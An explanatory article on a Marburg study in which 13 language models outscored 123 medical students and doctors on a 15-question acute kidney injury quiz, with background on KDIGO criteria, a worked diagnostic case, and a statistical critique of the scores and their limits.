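# The Marburg study of language models and doctors on acute kidney injury, and the evidence on real diagnosis

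## Acute kidney injury and the steps of a diagnosis

In May 2025, researchers from the University of Marburg in Germany invited visitors in the exhibition area of a medical congress to take a 15-question test about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The 123 medical students and doctors who finished it averaged 49%, while 13 large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, averaged 90% on the same questions (Russ, Bedenbender and colleagues, 2026, *Potential of large language models for rapid clinical information support*). The test did not require anyone to diagnose a patient. Some news reports on the Marburg scores added that such models struggle with real diagnosis, but that claim came from a separate American study of textbook cases, published eleven days later.

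### What acute kidney injury is

The kidneys filter waste and surplus water out of the blood. In acute kidney injury (AKI), that filtering drops within hours or days, and water, salts and waste products build up in the body. Doctors usually notice AKI through creatinine, a waste product that muscle releases at a fairly steady rate. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine as fast as it arrives, but when the kidneys filter less, its level in the blood rises. The term AKI covers every cause of such a drop, so the diagnosis alone doesn't identify why the kidneys lost function.

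AKI is common in hospital. Cerda, Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *The global epidemiology of acute kidney injury*, estimate that it affects one in five hospitalised adults and 50–60% of critically ill patients. The Marburg team cites lower figures of 10–15% of admissions and up to half of patients in intensive care. Much of the variation between estimates arises because some researchers ignore urine output and many have no record of a patient's normal creatinine to compare with.

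AKI often accompanies other serious illness, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm AKI itself causes. In the older studies that Cerda and colleagues summarise, about 24% of adults with AKI died. They also describe a British study that followed patients for five years after a hospital stay. Chronic kidney disease progressed in 30% of those who had had moderate or severe AKI, compared with 7% of similar patients without AKI.

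Early diagnosis matters because some causes are reversible, and because staff who have not noticed the injury may keep giving drugs that make it worse. But creatinine has to accumulate before it looks abnormal, and *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models to Identify Emergency Department Patients* (2026) warns that both creatinine and urine output can lag days behind the start of the injury. According to the clinical overview *Acute Kidney Injury*, a blood test may be normal right after the damage, with a fall in urine output the only sign.

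Recognising acute kidney injury early probably helps only when it changes what clinicians do next. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised trial with 180 high-risk patients, in which a computed risk score triggered an early visit from a kidney specialist. The early visits did not reduce the peak change in creatinine, and ward teams were less likely to follow the specialists' advice in that group than under usual care. Perschinka, Peer and Joannidis (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und akute Nierenschädigung* (a German review of AI and AKI), report that electronic alerts in more than 10,000 patients did not reduce deaths or the need for dialysis, whereas studies that tied alerts to a fixed set of actions did report fewer deaths.

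### The KDIGO definition and its stages

The standard definition comes from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), a nonprofit foundation that writes international guidelines. Its 2012 guideline on AKI is the one on which the Marburg team based its questions. Under that guideline a patient has AKI if any one of these holds:

- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL (26.5 μmol/L) within 48 hours;
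- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline, meaning the usual level, and the rise happened or presumably happened within the past seven days;
- urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

The guideline then grades severity. Where creatinine and urine point to different stages, the higher one counts.

| Stage | Creatinine | Urine output |
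|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline multiplied by 1.5–1.9, or a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL | Under 0.5 mL per kg per hour, lasting 6–12 hours |
| 2 | Baseline multiplied by 2.0–2.9 | Under 0.5 mL per kg per hour, lasting 12 hours or more |
| 3 | Baseline multiplied by 3.0 or more, or a level of 4.0 mg/dL or more, or the start of dialysis or similar treatment | Under 0.3 mL per kg per hour, lasting 24 hours or more, or no urine for 12 hours or more |

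Patients under 18 also qualify as stage 3 if their estimated filtration rate is below 35 mL per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface.

A new guideline is coming but has not yet replaced these rules. KDIGO (2026) opened a draft for public comment until 11 May 2026, and in its October newsletter KDIGO still called the guideline "forthcoming". According to KDIGO's feedback form, the draft widens the definition to one or more abnormalities of kidney "function or structure" arising within up to seven days, and suggests a second blood marker, cystatin C, for patients in whom creatinine is less accurate. The case for looking at structure is strong. In a study of deceased kidney donors that Cerda and colleagues cite, 49% of those whose biopsies showed severe damage to the kidney tubules did not meet the creatinine criteria for AKI. Once the new guideline appears, a doctor or a model that has learned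 it could lose marks on a test written to the 2012 rules.

### From a blood result to a treatment

In an invented example, a 72-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg had a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL on a routine blood test five days ago. Today, in the emergency department, it is 1.6. Two results five days apart cannot show whether her creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, as the first criterion requires. She meets the second criterion because her creatinine has risen to 1.78 times its earlier level, above the threshold of 1.5, in less than a week. She therefore has stage 1 AKI. At 1.8 mg/dL she would enter stage 2, and at 2.7 stage 3. Low urine output could also have established the diagnosis. At her weight, the threshold is 35 mL an hour for six hours, or 210 mL in total.

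Cases like hers are easy to overlook. In a large set of electronic medical records, *Unexpectedly high rate of unrecognized acute kidney injury and its trend* found that clinicians had not recognised about three-quarters of AKI cases, most of them stage 1.

Doctors can recognise AKI by arithmetic, but they still have to find the cause. *Integrating the Urea-to-Creatinine Ratio with Clinical Variables to Improve Etiological Discrimination* (2026) sets out the three groups into which doctors traditionally sort the possible causes. In "pre-renal" AKI, too little blood reaches the kidneys, for instance because of dehydration or heart failure. In "intrinsic" AKI, the kidney tissue itself is damaged, for instance by a drug or inflammation. In "post-renal" AKI, something such as a stone or a tumour blocks the flow of urine. Any of these can raise creatinine from 0.9 to 1.6, but the treatments have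 little in common. A dehydrated patient needs fluid, which can harm a patient with heart failure and does nothing to remove a stone.

The doctor starts with the history. The woman has been vomiting for three days and has drunk little. She takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water, for her blood pressure. When the doctor asks directly about non-prescription drugs, she mentions taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can reduce blood flow through the kidneys and occasionally inflames them. On examination, her mouth is dry and her blood pressure falls when she stands up.

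The doctor uses these findings to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them. Dehydration, made worse by the two drugs, goes at the top. The other possibilities are damage to the tubules (the fine tubes that process the filtered fluid) from several days of poor blood flow, an inflammatory reaction to ibuprofen, inflammation of the kidney's filters, and a blockage. The doctor chooses the next tests based on this list and may never test for a condition that is missing from it.

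Examining the urine under a microscope helps to separate these causes. *Acute Kidney Injury in Childhood Nephrotic Syndrome* is about children with one kidney disease, but it describes the usual findings: a sample with little abnormal in it fits a blood flow problem, granular casts (tiny plugs of debris) suggest injured tubules, white cells may mean infection or inflammation, and misshapen red cells are a reason to look for disease in the kidney's filters. It adds that a disease can be present even when its usual sign is missing.

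Another test uses the fact that kidneys short of blood hold on to salt. The doctor calculates the fractional excretion of sodium, the share of filtered sodium that ends up in the urine:

(urine sodium × blood creatinine) ÷ (blood sodium × urine creatinine)

The patient has a urine sodium of 20 mmol/L, a blood sodium of 140 mmol/L, a urine creatinine of 80 mg/dL and a blood creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, so her fractional excretion of sodium is (20 × 1.6) ÷ (140 × 80), or about 0.3%. A value below 1% points to poor blood flow. *Diagnostic accuracy of the blood urea-to-creatinine ratio for differentiating AKI etiologies* reports that the test detects 90% of cases caused by poor blood flow and correctly excludes 82% of those with damage inside the kidney, but that these figures fall to 83% and 66% in people who have chronic kidney disease or take diuretics. If the doctor thought the two explanations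 equally likely beforehand, a low value would raise the probability of poor blood flow to 83% using the first pair of figures, but only to 71% using the second pair, which applies to this patient because she takes a diuretic.

The next step is an ultrasound scan to look for a blockage. *Acute kidney injury in urological conditions* (Weerapolchai, Lumlertgul and colleagues, 2026) describes imaging as integral to diagnosing obstructive AKI. Her scan shows no blockage, and her urine contains no casts or unusual cells.

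The doctor stops the ibuprofen, pauses the diuretic, gives fluid and repeats the creatinine test over the next few days. The response to treatment also helps identify the cause. If creatinine falls back towards 0.9, dehydration becomes the final diagnosis, which is the condition the doctor settles on once the relevant findings are in. If creatinine stays high, damaged tubules become a more likely cause.

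Specialists can disagree about the cause of AKI even when they have the patient's full file. In a hospital audit of a urine test for AKI, *Clinical Implementation of Urinary Neutrophil Gelatinase-Associated Lipocalin Testing*, reviewers assigned each case a cause after the fact. They initially disagreed on 27.4% of cases and had to reconsider them, and they left 5.3% undetermined. Anyone who writes a test on the causes of AKI therefore has to use judgement to choose the correct answer for some patients.

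### Language models and reasoning models

A large language model is an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions. It works from whatever someone types, uploads or connects to it. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in working through intermediate steps before it answers. Given the woman's two creatinine values, it might compute their ratio, compare it with the KDIGO thresholds and weigh the three groups of causes before giving an answer. The Marburg team tested both kinds of model.

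Perschinka and colleagues review the older kind of AI in kidney medicine. These programs use measurements such as creatinine and urine output to calculate a patient's risk of developing AKI. They do not hold conversations and usually do not name a cause, so their results are weak evidence of how language models perform, and vice versa.

### The same patient in four kinds of test

A single-answer question, a multiple-choice question with exactly one option counted as correct, would describe the woman in a few lines: her age, three days of vomiting, the diuretic and the ibuprofen, both creatinine values, a fractional sodium excretion of 0.3% and a clear ultrasound. It would then list five possible causes. Somebody else has already gathered, selected and partly interpreted the findings, and the right answer is among the options, so a blind guess succeeds one time in five. Other questions involve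 no patient and might ask only for the smallest 48-hour rise in creatinine that counts as AKI. The Marburg test had two such short case descriptions (case vignettes) and a mixture of both sorts of question, which the team revised until each had a single best answer. A real patient's illness may not have a single best answer, and this woman could have dehydration and early tubule damage at once.

A case told in stages gives the test-taker only part of this information at first. The test-taker reads about the vomiting and the medicines, then has to write a differential diagnosis without options to choose from. The examination and blood results come next, followed by the urine and the scan. Each stage brings new questions about which test to order, what the final diagnosis is, or how to treat it. This format can reveal when someone settles on dehydration at once and never considers a blockage.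 But it still supplies the findings in a sensible order, and it provides the scan result whether or not the test-taker thought to ask for a scan.

Her hospital record would be longer and much less tidy. It might hold years of letters, a medication list, nurses' notes and dozens of blood values, most of them irrelevant to her kidneys. The earlier creatinine of 0.9 may be in her family doctor's system and missing here, in which case 1.6 could be a sudden rise or her normal level. The ibuprofen appears only if somebody asked about it and wrote down the answer. But the record also contains clues from the clinicians who treated her. An order for an ultrasound shows that someone suspected a blockage, and researchers have to remove the discharge letter because it gives the diagnosis. The correct answer for scoring is also hard to establish. Cerda and colleagues report that, among more than four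 million hospital stays of US veterans, 21.3% of patients met the creatinine criteria for AKI but only 13.9% had a diagnosis code for it. A researcher who scored a model against the codes would mark it wrong for identifying AKI in some of the patients who met the criteria but had no code.

In a live consultation, the test-taker starts with a woman who says she has been sick and feels dizzy. She does not mention her kidneys, and there is no creatinine value until somebody orders the test. The test-taker has to decide what to ask, notice when an answer is incomplete, and judge when there is enough information to act. If asked about medicines, she may name the diuretic but leave out the ibuprofen, because she thinks of it as something from the supermarket. A doctor in the room can also see that her mouth is dry and measure her blood pressure when she stands. A model that communicates only by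 text depends on her, or someone with her, to report these signs, and she may not know that they matter.

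## The Marburg test and its results

Russ and colleagues published the comparison in *Scientific Reports* on 2 April 2026, eleven months after collecting the human answers. Philipp Russ and the kidney specialist Ivica Grgic led the work at Marburg University and its hospital. The hospital also develops medical AI. According to the German science news service idw, its program DokPro takes a structured history from emergency patients once a critical condition has been ruled out. DokPro was not included in the kidney test, which covered only publicly available, general-purpose language models.

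Russ and his co-authors wanted to measure how well language models identify and apply facts about AKI. Other researchers had already tried the models on kidney questions, but the team knew of no systematic comparison between several models and medical professionals in scenarios close to practice.

### Writing the questions

Two board-certified specialists in internal medicine wrote the test. One was also a certified nephrologist, and both had taught medical students and qualified doctors. They followed the 2012 KDIGO guideline closely and added kidney knowledge that doctors routinely learn in training.

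Experts within the study team then reviewed the draft in several rounds. They checked each question against the guideline, assessed its clarity and difficulty, and revised the draft until everyone agreed. Nobody formally validated the questionnaire before the congress.

The finished test opened with a short description of a patient and five multiple-choice questions, followed by a second patient and ten more questions. Some questions stood alone, so a test-taker who misread a case could still score on those. Both people and models received the questions in German.

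Each correct answer earned one point, for a maximum of 15. One question is therefore worth 6.7 percentage points, so models scoring 93% and 100% differ by a single answer. The scoring ignored how anyone reached an answer, so a lucky guess counted as much as knowledge. Russ and colleagues put the full wording of the questions in a supplementary file and do not give the number of options per question in the article. Blind guessing would score 3 points on average with five options per question and 3.75 with four.

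### The people at the stand

The German Society of Internal Medicine held its 131st annual congress in Wiesbaden from 3 to 6 May 2025, and about 9,000 people attended. The Marburg team set up an unstaffed stand in a partly separated area of the exhibition. Visitors took the test on two laptops in front of a large screen that displayed the question "Are you smarter than AI?", and they could ask for technical help.

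The team presented the test as a contest to attract more visitors. Participants learned that 13 language models had just answered the same questions. They ticked a box to give consent, took the test anonymously, and reported their gender, career stage and field. At the end they guessed the models' average score. After guessing, they saw a bar chart of their own score beside those of the 13 models. The team excluded repeat attempts.

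A total of 123 people finished, about 1.4% of those at the congress. There were 56 women and 59 men, and eight people did not give their gender. Of the 123, 44 were medical students and 79 were doctors at every career stage, from residents, who are still training in a specialty, to heads of department.

Sixty-seven of the doctors worked in internal medicine, six were general practitioners, and six named another field or none. Only three gave nephrology as their subspecialty. The human average therefore mostly reflects the scores of students and of internists who were generalists or specialised in other fields. Such internists see AKI on their wards, but kidney disease is not their main work. Russ and colleagues had not set out to recruit kidney specialists. They argue that all internists should know AKI well because it occurs in every subspecialty of internal medicine.

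### The models and their instructions

The team compared the doctors with 13 language models that were publicly available in April 2025. It chose models that varied in how they were built, trained and accessed, and included both commercial and openly available systems. Six came from OpenAI, two each from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one each from Anthropic, xAI and the French company Mistral.

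Some of these models were closely related. For instance, OpenAI's o3-mini and o3-mini-high are the same reasoning model at two levels of effort. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental are also reasoning models.

The researchers reached each model through its developer's chat page or through an API, a connection that lets a program send text to the model. They left all settings at their defaults and sent both cases and all 15 questions in a single message, with the instruction "Please answer the questions and provide an overview of your answer options". The instruction did not mention kidneys, guidelines or a medical role. They tested each model once, which gave 195 answers in total.

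### How the models scored

Four models answered everything correctly, and five more made one mistake each. Russ and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Developer | Points out of 15 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | OpenAI | 15 | 100% |
| ChatGPT o3-mini-high | OpenAI | 15 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 15 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 15 | 100% |
| ChatGPT o3-mini | OpenAI | 14 | 93% |
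| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Google | 14 | 93% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 14 | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 14 | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral | 14 | 93% |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 13 | 87% |
| ChatGPT 4 | OpenAI | 11 | 73% |
| ChatGPT 4.5 | OpenAI | 11 | 73% |
| ChatGPT 4o-mini | OpenAI | 11 | 73% |

The 13 models scored 176 points in total, an average of 13.5 each, or 90%. They missed 19 of 195 answers, and three OpenAI models accounted for 12 of those misses. The other ten models together got 95% right.

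Neither a model's age nor its type predicts its ranking very well. ChatGPT 4, from 2023, and the much newer ChatGPT 4.5 both scored 11 points, and Mistral Small 3.1, a comparatively small model, beat them both. All four reasoning models scored 14 or 15, but so did five of the nine others, and three of the four models with full marks were not reasoning models. The test was easy for most of the models, which left little room for extra reasoning to raise their scores.

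### How the people scored

The 123 participants averaged 7.3 points, or 49%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The median was 7 points, and the middle half of the group scored between 6 and 10.

Russ and colleagues give the results by career stage as percentages, and the table below adds the equivalent in points. Some of the point values are not whole numbers because a median or quartile can lie between two people's scores.

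| Career stage | People | Median score | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 44 | 43% (6.5 points) | 22–67% (3.25–10 points) |
| Residents | 29 | 47% (7 points) | 40–70% (6–10.5 points) |
| Board-certified specialists | 31 | 53% (8 points) | 40–60% (6–9 points) |
| Attending physicians | 12 | 47% (7 points) | 33–47% (5–7 points) |
| Chief physicians | 7 | 47% (7 points) | 40–67% (6–10 points) |

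Experience made little difference to scores. The typical specialist got one and a half more questions right than the typical student, and doctors in more senior posts did no better than residents. Students' scores varied the most. About a quarter of students scored 3 points or fewer, roughly what guessing would produce, while another quarter scored 10 or more, beating most of the senior doctors.

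The team used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and compares the groups' ranks, to check whether the career stages differed by more than chance. The result was p = 0.64, meaning that if career stage made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 64% of the time. The team says that the small groups, the wide spread of scores within them or the informal setting could have hidden a real difference, so it does not conclude that students know as much about AKI as heads of department.

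### Where the two groups overlapped

Twenty participants (16%) scored at least 11 points, matching or beating the three weakest models, and ten of them scored 12 or more. The other 103 participants scored below every model.

Russ and colleagues report a top human score of 13 points, achieved by one person and equal to Grok-3's. On that count, nine of the 13 models outscored every human participant. However, the article also reproduces an example of the feedback screen in which the participant has 14 points and ranks ahead of four models. That ranking fits the table of model scores, but the researchers do not explain why the score is above the reported human maximum. The screen may be a demonstration and not a real visitor's result. Either way, one extra point for one person would change the human average by less than a hundredth of a point.

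The article gives averages and standard deviations but no significance test for the difference between people and models. The team describes the study as exploratory and did not choose the number of participants for hypothesis testing.

### Speed and expectations

People took 7.3 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire (coincidentally the same number as their average score), and the middle half took between 5.4 and 9.0 minutes. The average works out to about half a minute per question, including the time to read the two cases. ChatGPT needed about half a minute for the entire test. Russ and colleagues give this time as an example, without naming the version. They report no times for the other models, saying only that the models finished in a fraction of the human time.

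Before seeing any results, the students and doctors who took part estimated the models' average score. Their guesses averaged 13.4 points, or 89%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The models' true average was 13.5. The participants therefore expected the models to score nearly twice as high as they themselves did.

### Trying other instructions

After the main test, the team examined whether the wording of the prompt affected the results. It gave the models that were still available three new versions: a neutral one, one that assigned a role, and one that referred to guidelines. Most models' results remained stable.

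Russ and colleagues single out Mistral Small 3.1 as the exception. It scored 14 in the main test and 15 when the researchers told it to respond like an experienced physician in a life-or-death situation. Language models can give different answers when asked the same question again, so the dramatic wording may have had nothing to do with the one-answer gain.

The researchers also advise caution here because several of the April 2025 versions were no longer available by the time of the follow-up and developers had updated others, so a changed score could come from a changed model. They recommend that future studies use fixed versions so that others can repeat the test, but concede that this is hard to reconcile with products that developers keep changing.

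### What the researchers concluded

Russ and colleagues interpret the scores as a measure of factual recall under test conditions. They write that the results do not prove clinical effectiveness and do not reflect real decisions or patient outcomes. They still think a model that retrieves guideline knowledge in seconds, at low cost and at any hour, could be particularly useful in emergency departments, on night shifts and in rural clinics, where staff have little time or help.

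The Marburg researchers worry most about hallucination, language models' tendency to produce false statements in fluent, convincing prose. They expect it to cause the most trouble in rare, complex or ambiguous cases, where knowing the guideline may not be enough. They also stress that a model is not in the room with the patient, so it cannot notice physical signs or build trust.

The Marburg team therefore wants models to stay in a supporting role and anything an AI system writes to be clearly labelled. Because developers keep changing their products, hospitals should test them regularly against clinical guidelines and in different settings. The team also calls for strong data protection and legal rules, and for doctors to keep final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. One possible technical remedy it mentions is to have a model look up relevant documents before it answers. Early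 projects on liver disease and sepsis suggest that this may improve accuracy, though safety problems remain.

The researchers address clinical decisions in one sentence of the article's discussion, writing that current language models cannot yet make them safely on their own. They cite a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* for this, not their own results, so the sentence does not support a headline such as Pattaya Mail's *AI outperforms humans in medical tests but falls short in real-world diagnosis*.

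Grgic and Russ also distinguish between knowledge and care in the Marburg statement that accompanied the study. The science portal Bionity published the statement on 23 April 2026 in a machine translation from German, under the headline *AI language models outperform medical specialists*. More than a third of the participants were students, not specialists. Grgic says that the doctors who treat patients remain responsible for them. Russ sees fast access to medical facts as an opportunity for everyday practice, but he adds that models can produce incorrect content and fail to grasp people in all their complexity. He hopes that doctors who use them well will have more time for their patients.

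## What the Marburg scores can and cannot show

A model with full marks on the Marburg test has answered 15 questions correctly, which is not much evidence about how it would do on another hundred. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests treating a test's questions as a random draw from a far larger pool of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of the model's true rate, meaning its success rate across the whole pool, and 15 questions give only a rough estimate.

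### How far to trust a score out of 15

If a model's true accuracy on AKI questions is *p* and its answers are independent, its chance of getting all 15 right is *p*¹⁵. A model that gets one question in ten wrong would therefore still have a 21% chance of full marks (0.9¹⁵).

A 95% confidence interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method excludes any rate that would produce a score at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. For a perfect score of 15, the lower limit is the rate *p* for which *p*¹⁵ = 0.025, or 78%. For 11 correct answers, the limits are 45% and 92%, because a model with a true rate of 45% would score 11 or more only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 92% would score 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

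| Points out of 15 | Models with this score | Share correct | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 100% | 78–100% |
| 14 | 5 | 93% | 68–99.8% |
| 13 | 1 | 87% | 60–98% |
| 11 | 3 | 73% | 45–92% |

The more familiar formula takes the standard error as √(score × (1 − score) ÷ 15) and extends the interval about two standard errors on each side of the score. For a perfect score the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, a certainty that 15 answers cannot justify. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for small tests and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson method. In one of its simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson method gives 80–100% for a perfect Marburg score and 48–89% for 11 points, which changes nothing important.

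The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because the questions were not fully independent. Several concerned the same patient, so a model that misread a case could lose more than one point for a single mistake. Each model was also tested only once, so nobody can tell whether a wrong answer reflects a gap in its knowledge or a slip it would not repeat. *Reliability and Performance Stability of Large Language Models in Medical Knowledge Assessment* (Stelling, Brink and colleagues, 2026) examined how stable the answers of ten models were between runs on a European board examination in nuclear medicine.

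The models' intervals overlap heavily, but comparing the models directly is more informative because they all answered the same questions. A model with 15 points and a model with 11 differ on four questions, and all four favour the first model. If the two were equally good, all four would favour the same model 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴). The widest gap in the ranking therefore misses the usual 5% threshold, even before correcting for the fact that it is the most extreme of 78 possible pairings. A chi-squared test across all 13 scores gives a p-value of roughly 0.04, which is weak evidence that the models were not all equally good. The three lowest-scoring models may well have been weaker, but the difference between 15 points and 14 is no reason to prefer one model to another.

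### Why the gap to the human average survives

The interval for the weakest models starts at 45%, below the human average of 49%. Taken alone, one of those models might have been no better than a typical participant, since a model with a true rate of 49% would score 11 or more about 5% of the time. But all 13 models, from six developers, scored at least 11, well above the human average. Luck is not a plausible explanation for that, even though the models learned from much of the same text and so their scores are not independent.

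The choice of questions is a bigger worry. Both groups answered the same 15, so the uncertainty depends on how much the gap between them varies from one question to another. Russ and colleagues give no results by question in the article. If we guess, pessimistically, that the gap had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across questions, the standard error of the average gap would be 30 ÷ √15, or 7.7 points. The average gap of 41 points would then have a 95% interval of about 24 to 58. The human average is much less uncertain because 123 people took the test. Its standard error is 2.9 ÷ √123, or about a quarter of one question.

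Russ and colleagues' exploratory design matters a great deal for comparisons between small groups, but much less for a gap this wide. The April 2025 models answered questions of this kind better than the people at the stand did. It is harder to judge whether those people are representative of doctors.

### Guessing, effort and help from others

The human average of 7.3 points overstates how many answers participants knew, because blind guessing alone would earn an average of 3 points with five options per question, or 3.75 with four. The simplest correction assumes that a participant knows some answers and guesses the rest. With five options, the number known, *k*, satisfies *k* + (15 − *k*) ÷ 5 = 7.3, so *k* is 5.4 questions, or 36%. With four options it is 4.7, or 32%. The same correction leaves the models at about 13 questions, which widens the gap. The correction is crude because it ignores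 partial knowledge, such as that of a doctor who can rule out three of five options and so guesses better than chance.

Participants had nothing to lose by doing badly. Test scores reflect effort as well as ability, according to *Identifying low test-taking effort during low-stakes tests*, and researchers who ignore low effort may underestimate what people know, according to *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*. Russ and colleagues list motivation and concentration at a busy congress among their study's limitations. However, people at the stand were invited to beat a machine, a stronger incentive than most anonymous questionnaires offer.

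Response times are a partial check. According to *Myths and realities*, some researchers use them to detect people who answer too fast to have considered a question properly. Three-quarters of the Marburg participants spent at least 5.4 minutes on the test, so few can have clicked straight through. But the lowest-scoring quarter of the students, 11 people, did about as well as guessers would. Even if all 11 had scored zero, the others would have averaged only 8.0 points, or 53%.

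Participants were unsupervised and, as the researchers acknowledge, could have conferred or searched online. Either would normally have raised human scores, so the true gap in unaided knowledge may be larger than 41 points. Self-selection could have raised or lowered the human scores, since the 1.4% of attendees who finished the test may have been unusually confident or just unusually curious about AI.

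The team rightly argues that every internist should know AKI well, since many patients with it never see a kidney specialist. That justifies testing internists, but their average doesn't show how nephrologists would score. Including 44 students matters less than it might seem, because the median in every group of doctors was 47% or 53%.

### What other surveys found

Doctors also scored low on a similar test in calmer surroundings, which suggests that the stand was not the main reason for the low Marburg scores. *An educational approach to improve outcomes in acute kidney injury (AKI)* (Xu, Baines and colleagues) describes a project that began in 2011 at two large English teaching hospitals. At organised sessions, doctors used keypads to answer 15 five-option questions about AKI. Senior clinicians had written the questions in the format of the Royal College of Physicians examinations. The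 319 doctors in the analysis averaged 44%, slightly below the Marburg participants. Of these doctors, 94% reported earlier teaching on AKI, but only 26% knew of their local guideline.

Other researchers have used different formats. Muniraju, Lillicrap and colleagues compared the answers of trainee hospital doctors around Newcastle with a list of ideal answers (*Diagnosis and management of acute kidney injury*, 2012). Rout, Mishra and colleagues asked residents at an Indian hospital to define AKI, name its causes and describe its treatment (*Impact of a Short Educational Session on Early Diagnosis and Management*, 2024). Noble, McKinnell and colleagues sent nine multiple-choice questions to general practices in Derbyshire (*Evaluating a process of academic detailing in primary care*, 2019).

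| Survey | Participants | Result before any teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Russ and colleagues | 123 students and doctors, Germany | Average 49% |
| Xu and colleagues | 319 hospital doctors, England | Average 44% |
| Muniraju and colleagues | 146 trainee hospital doctors, England | Median 9.5 out of 20 (48%) |
| Rout and colleagues | 110 residents in seven fields, India | Average 51% |
| Noble and colleagues | 341 general practitioners, England | Average 65% |

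These percentages come from different questions, and whoever writes a test decides how hard it is. In one short audit, *Assessment of Knowledge and Practice Gaps*, 102 hospital doctors did far better, averaging 3.61 out of 4 on AKI caused by contrast agents (substances that make blood vessels visible on some scans), and 89% knew the KDIGO definition. But in *Attitudes and practices of Chinese physicians regarding chronic kidney disease*, only 42.8% of doctors reported knowing the KDIGO criteria, and awareness was much lower outside nephrology. Chronic kidney disease is a different subject, but primary care doctors struggled with it too. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Knowledge and Self-Perceived Competence Regarding Chronic Kidney Disease Management*, 233 of them in Saudi Arabia answered a median of 5 out of 11 questions correctly.

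An average of 49% is therefore fairly ordinary for non-specialists on a broad AKI test. The English hospital survey also partly answers the objection that nobody has replicated the Marburg study, since it supports the finding about doctors, though not the comparison with models.

Doctors can also improve quickly. The Indian residents went from 51% to 76% on the same questions immediately after a 30-minute lecture. Over a year of teaching, the Derbyshire general practitioners' average rose from 65% to 88%, on partly different questions. Xu and colleagues had much less success, with 47% after a year of lectures, case discussions and online cases. Still, part of the gap between the Marburg participants and the models came from material that a doctor can learn in an afternoon or look up on the ward. The Marburg team did not test doctors who had the guideline open. Since the team recommends language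 models as a fast way to retrieve facts, that comparison would have been more useful than testing doctors from memory.

### Why department heads did not outscore students

The team's explanation that the groups were too small is fair for the most senior doctors. If scores in each group varied by the overall standard deviation of 2.9 points, the difference between seven department heads and 44 students would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way, so the team could easily have missed a real advantage of two questions.

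But the study included enough doctors to detect a large overall effect of medical experience, such as three or four more correct answers, and it found none. With all 79 doctors in one group, the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points, and every group of doctors had a median within 1.5 points of the students' median.

One possible reason is that people who studied the guidelines recently do better on questions about them. Samaan, Aoike and colleagues (2022), in *Medical students’ and health professionals’ knowledge regarding acute kidney injury*, surveyed 424 people in São Paulo. Among students and residents, 87.5% recognised a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours as a sign of AKI, compared with 58.6% of fully trained physicians in non-surgical fields. Samaan and colleagues suggest that the physicians trained before the current definitions existed. The physicians knew more about drugs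 that harm the kidneys. For example, 94.9% of them knew that the antibiotic vancomycin can cause such harm, compared with 73.6% of students and residents. The Marburg test kept close to the guideline, so it may measure little of what doctors learn on the job.

Written AKI tests can detect differences between groups. Muniraju and colleagues found lower scores among more junior trainees. In India, internal medicine residents averaged 67%, compared with 43% for critical care residents. The Marburg study allowed less comparison of this kind because most of its doctors worked in internal medicine.

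The spread of the Marburg scores shows that the test did separate people, though not by rank. If all 123 had known equally much, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of at most √(15 × 0.49 × 0.51), or 1.9 points, but the actual figure was 2.9. Luck therefore accounts for at most 3.7 of the variance (the standard deviation squared) of 8.4, and more than half of the variation came from lasting differences between people, in knowledge or perhaps in effort. To learn whether the test measures kidney expertise, the team could have given it to a few dozen nephrologists. Scores near 15 would have suggested that the models showed specialist-level recall, while scores of 9 or 10 would have cast doubt on the questions. The study included only three nephrologists, too few to settle this, and Russ and colleagues do not report those three scores separately.

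### New questions on a public guideline

Russ and colleagues list the questionnaire's lack of formal validation among the study's weaknesses. Four models from three developers agreed with the team's answer key on all 15 questions, so the key is unlikely to be mistaken or eccentric. But this doesn't show that the questions cover the right topics or have the right difficulty. Russ and colleagues concede that 15 questions cannot cover kidney medicine, and without results for each question, readers can't tell whether people lost points on definitions, causes or treatment.

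Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can inflate a score without any gain in ability. The models are unlikely to have seen these exact questions, because the team wrote its own, in German, and published them about a year after testing the models. But standard teaching questions on AKI tend to resemble one another, so the models may have seen similar ones.

The facts behind the questions, however, very probably appeared many times in the models' training data, because textbooks, lecture notes and medical websites have repeated the KDIGO thresholds since 2012. The article also does not specify whether any of the developers' chat pages could search the web during the test.

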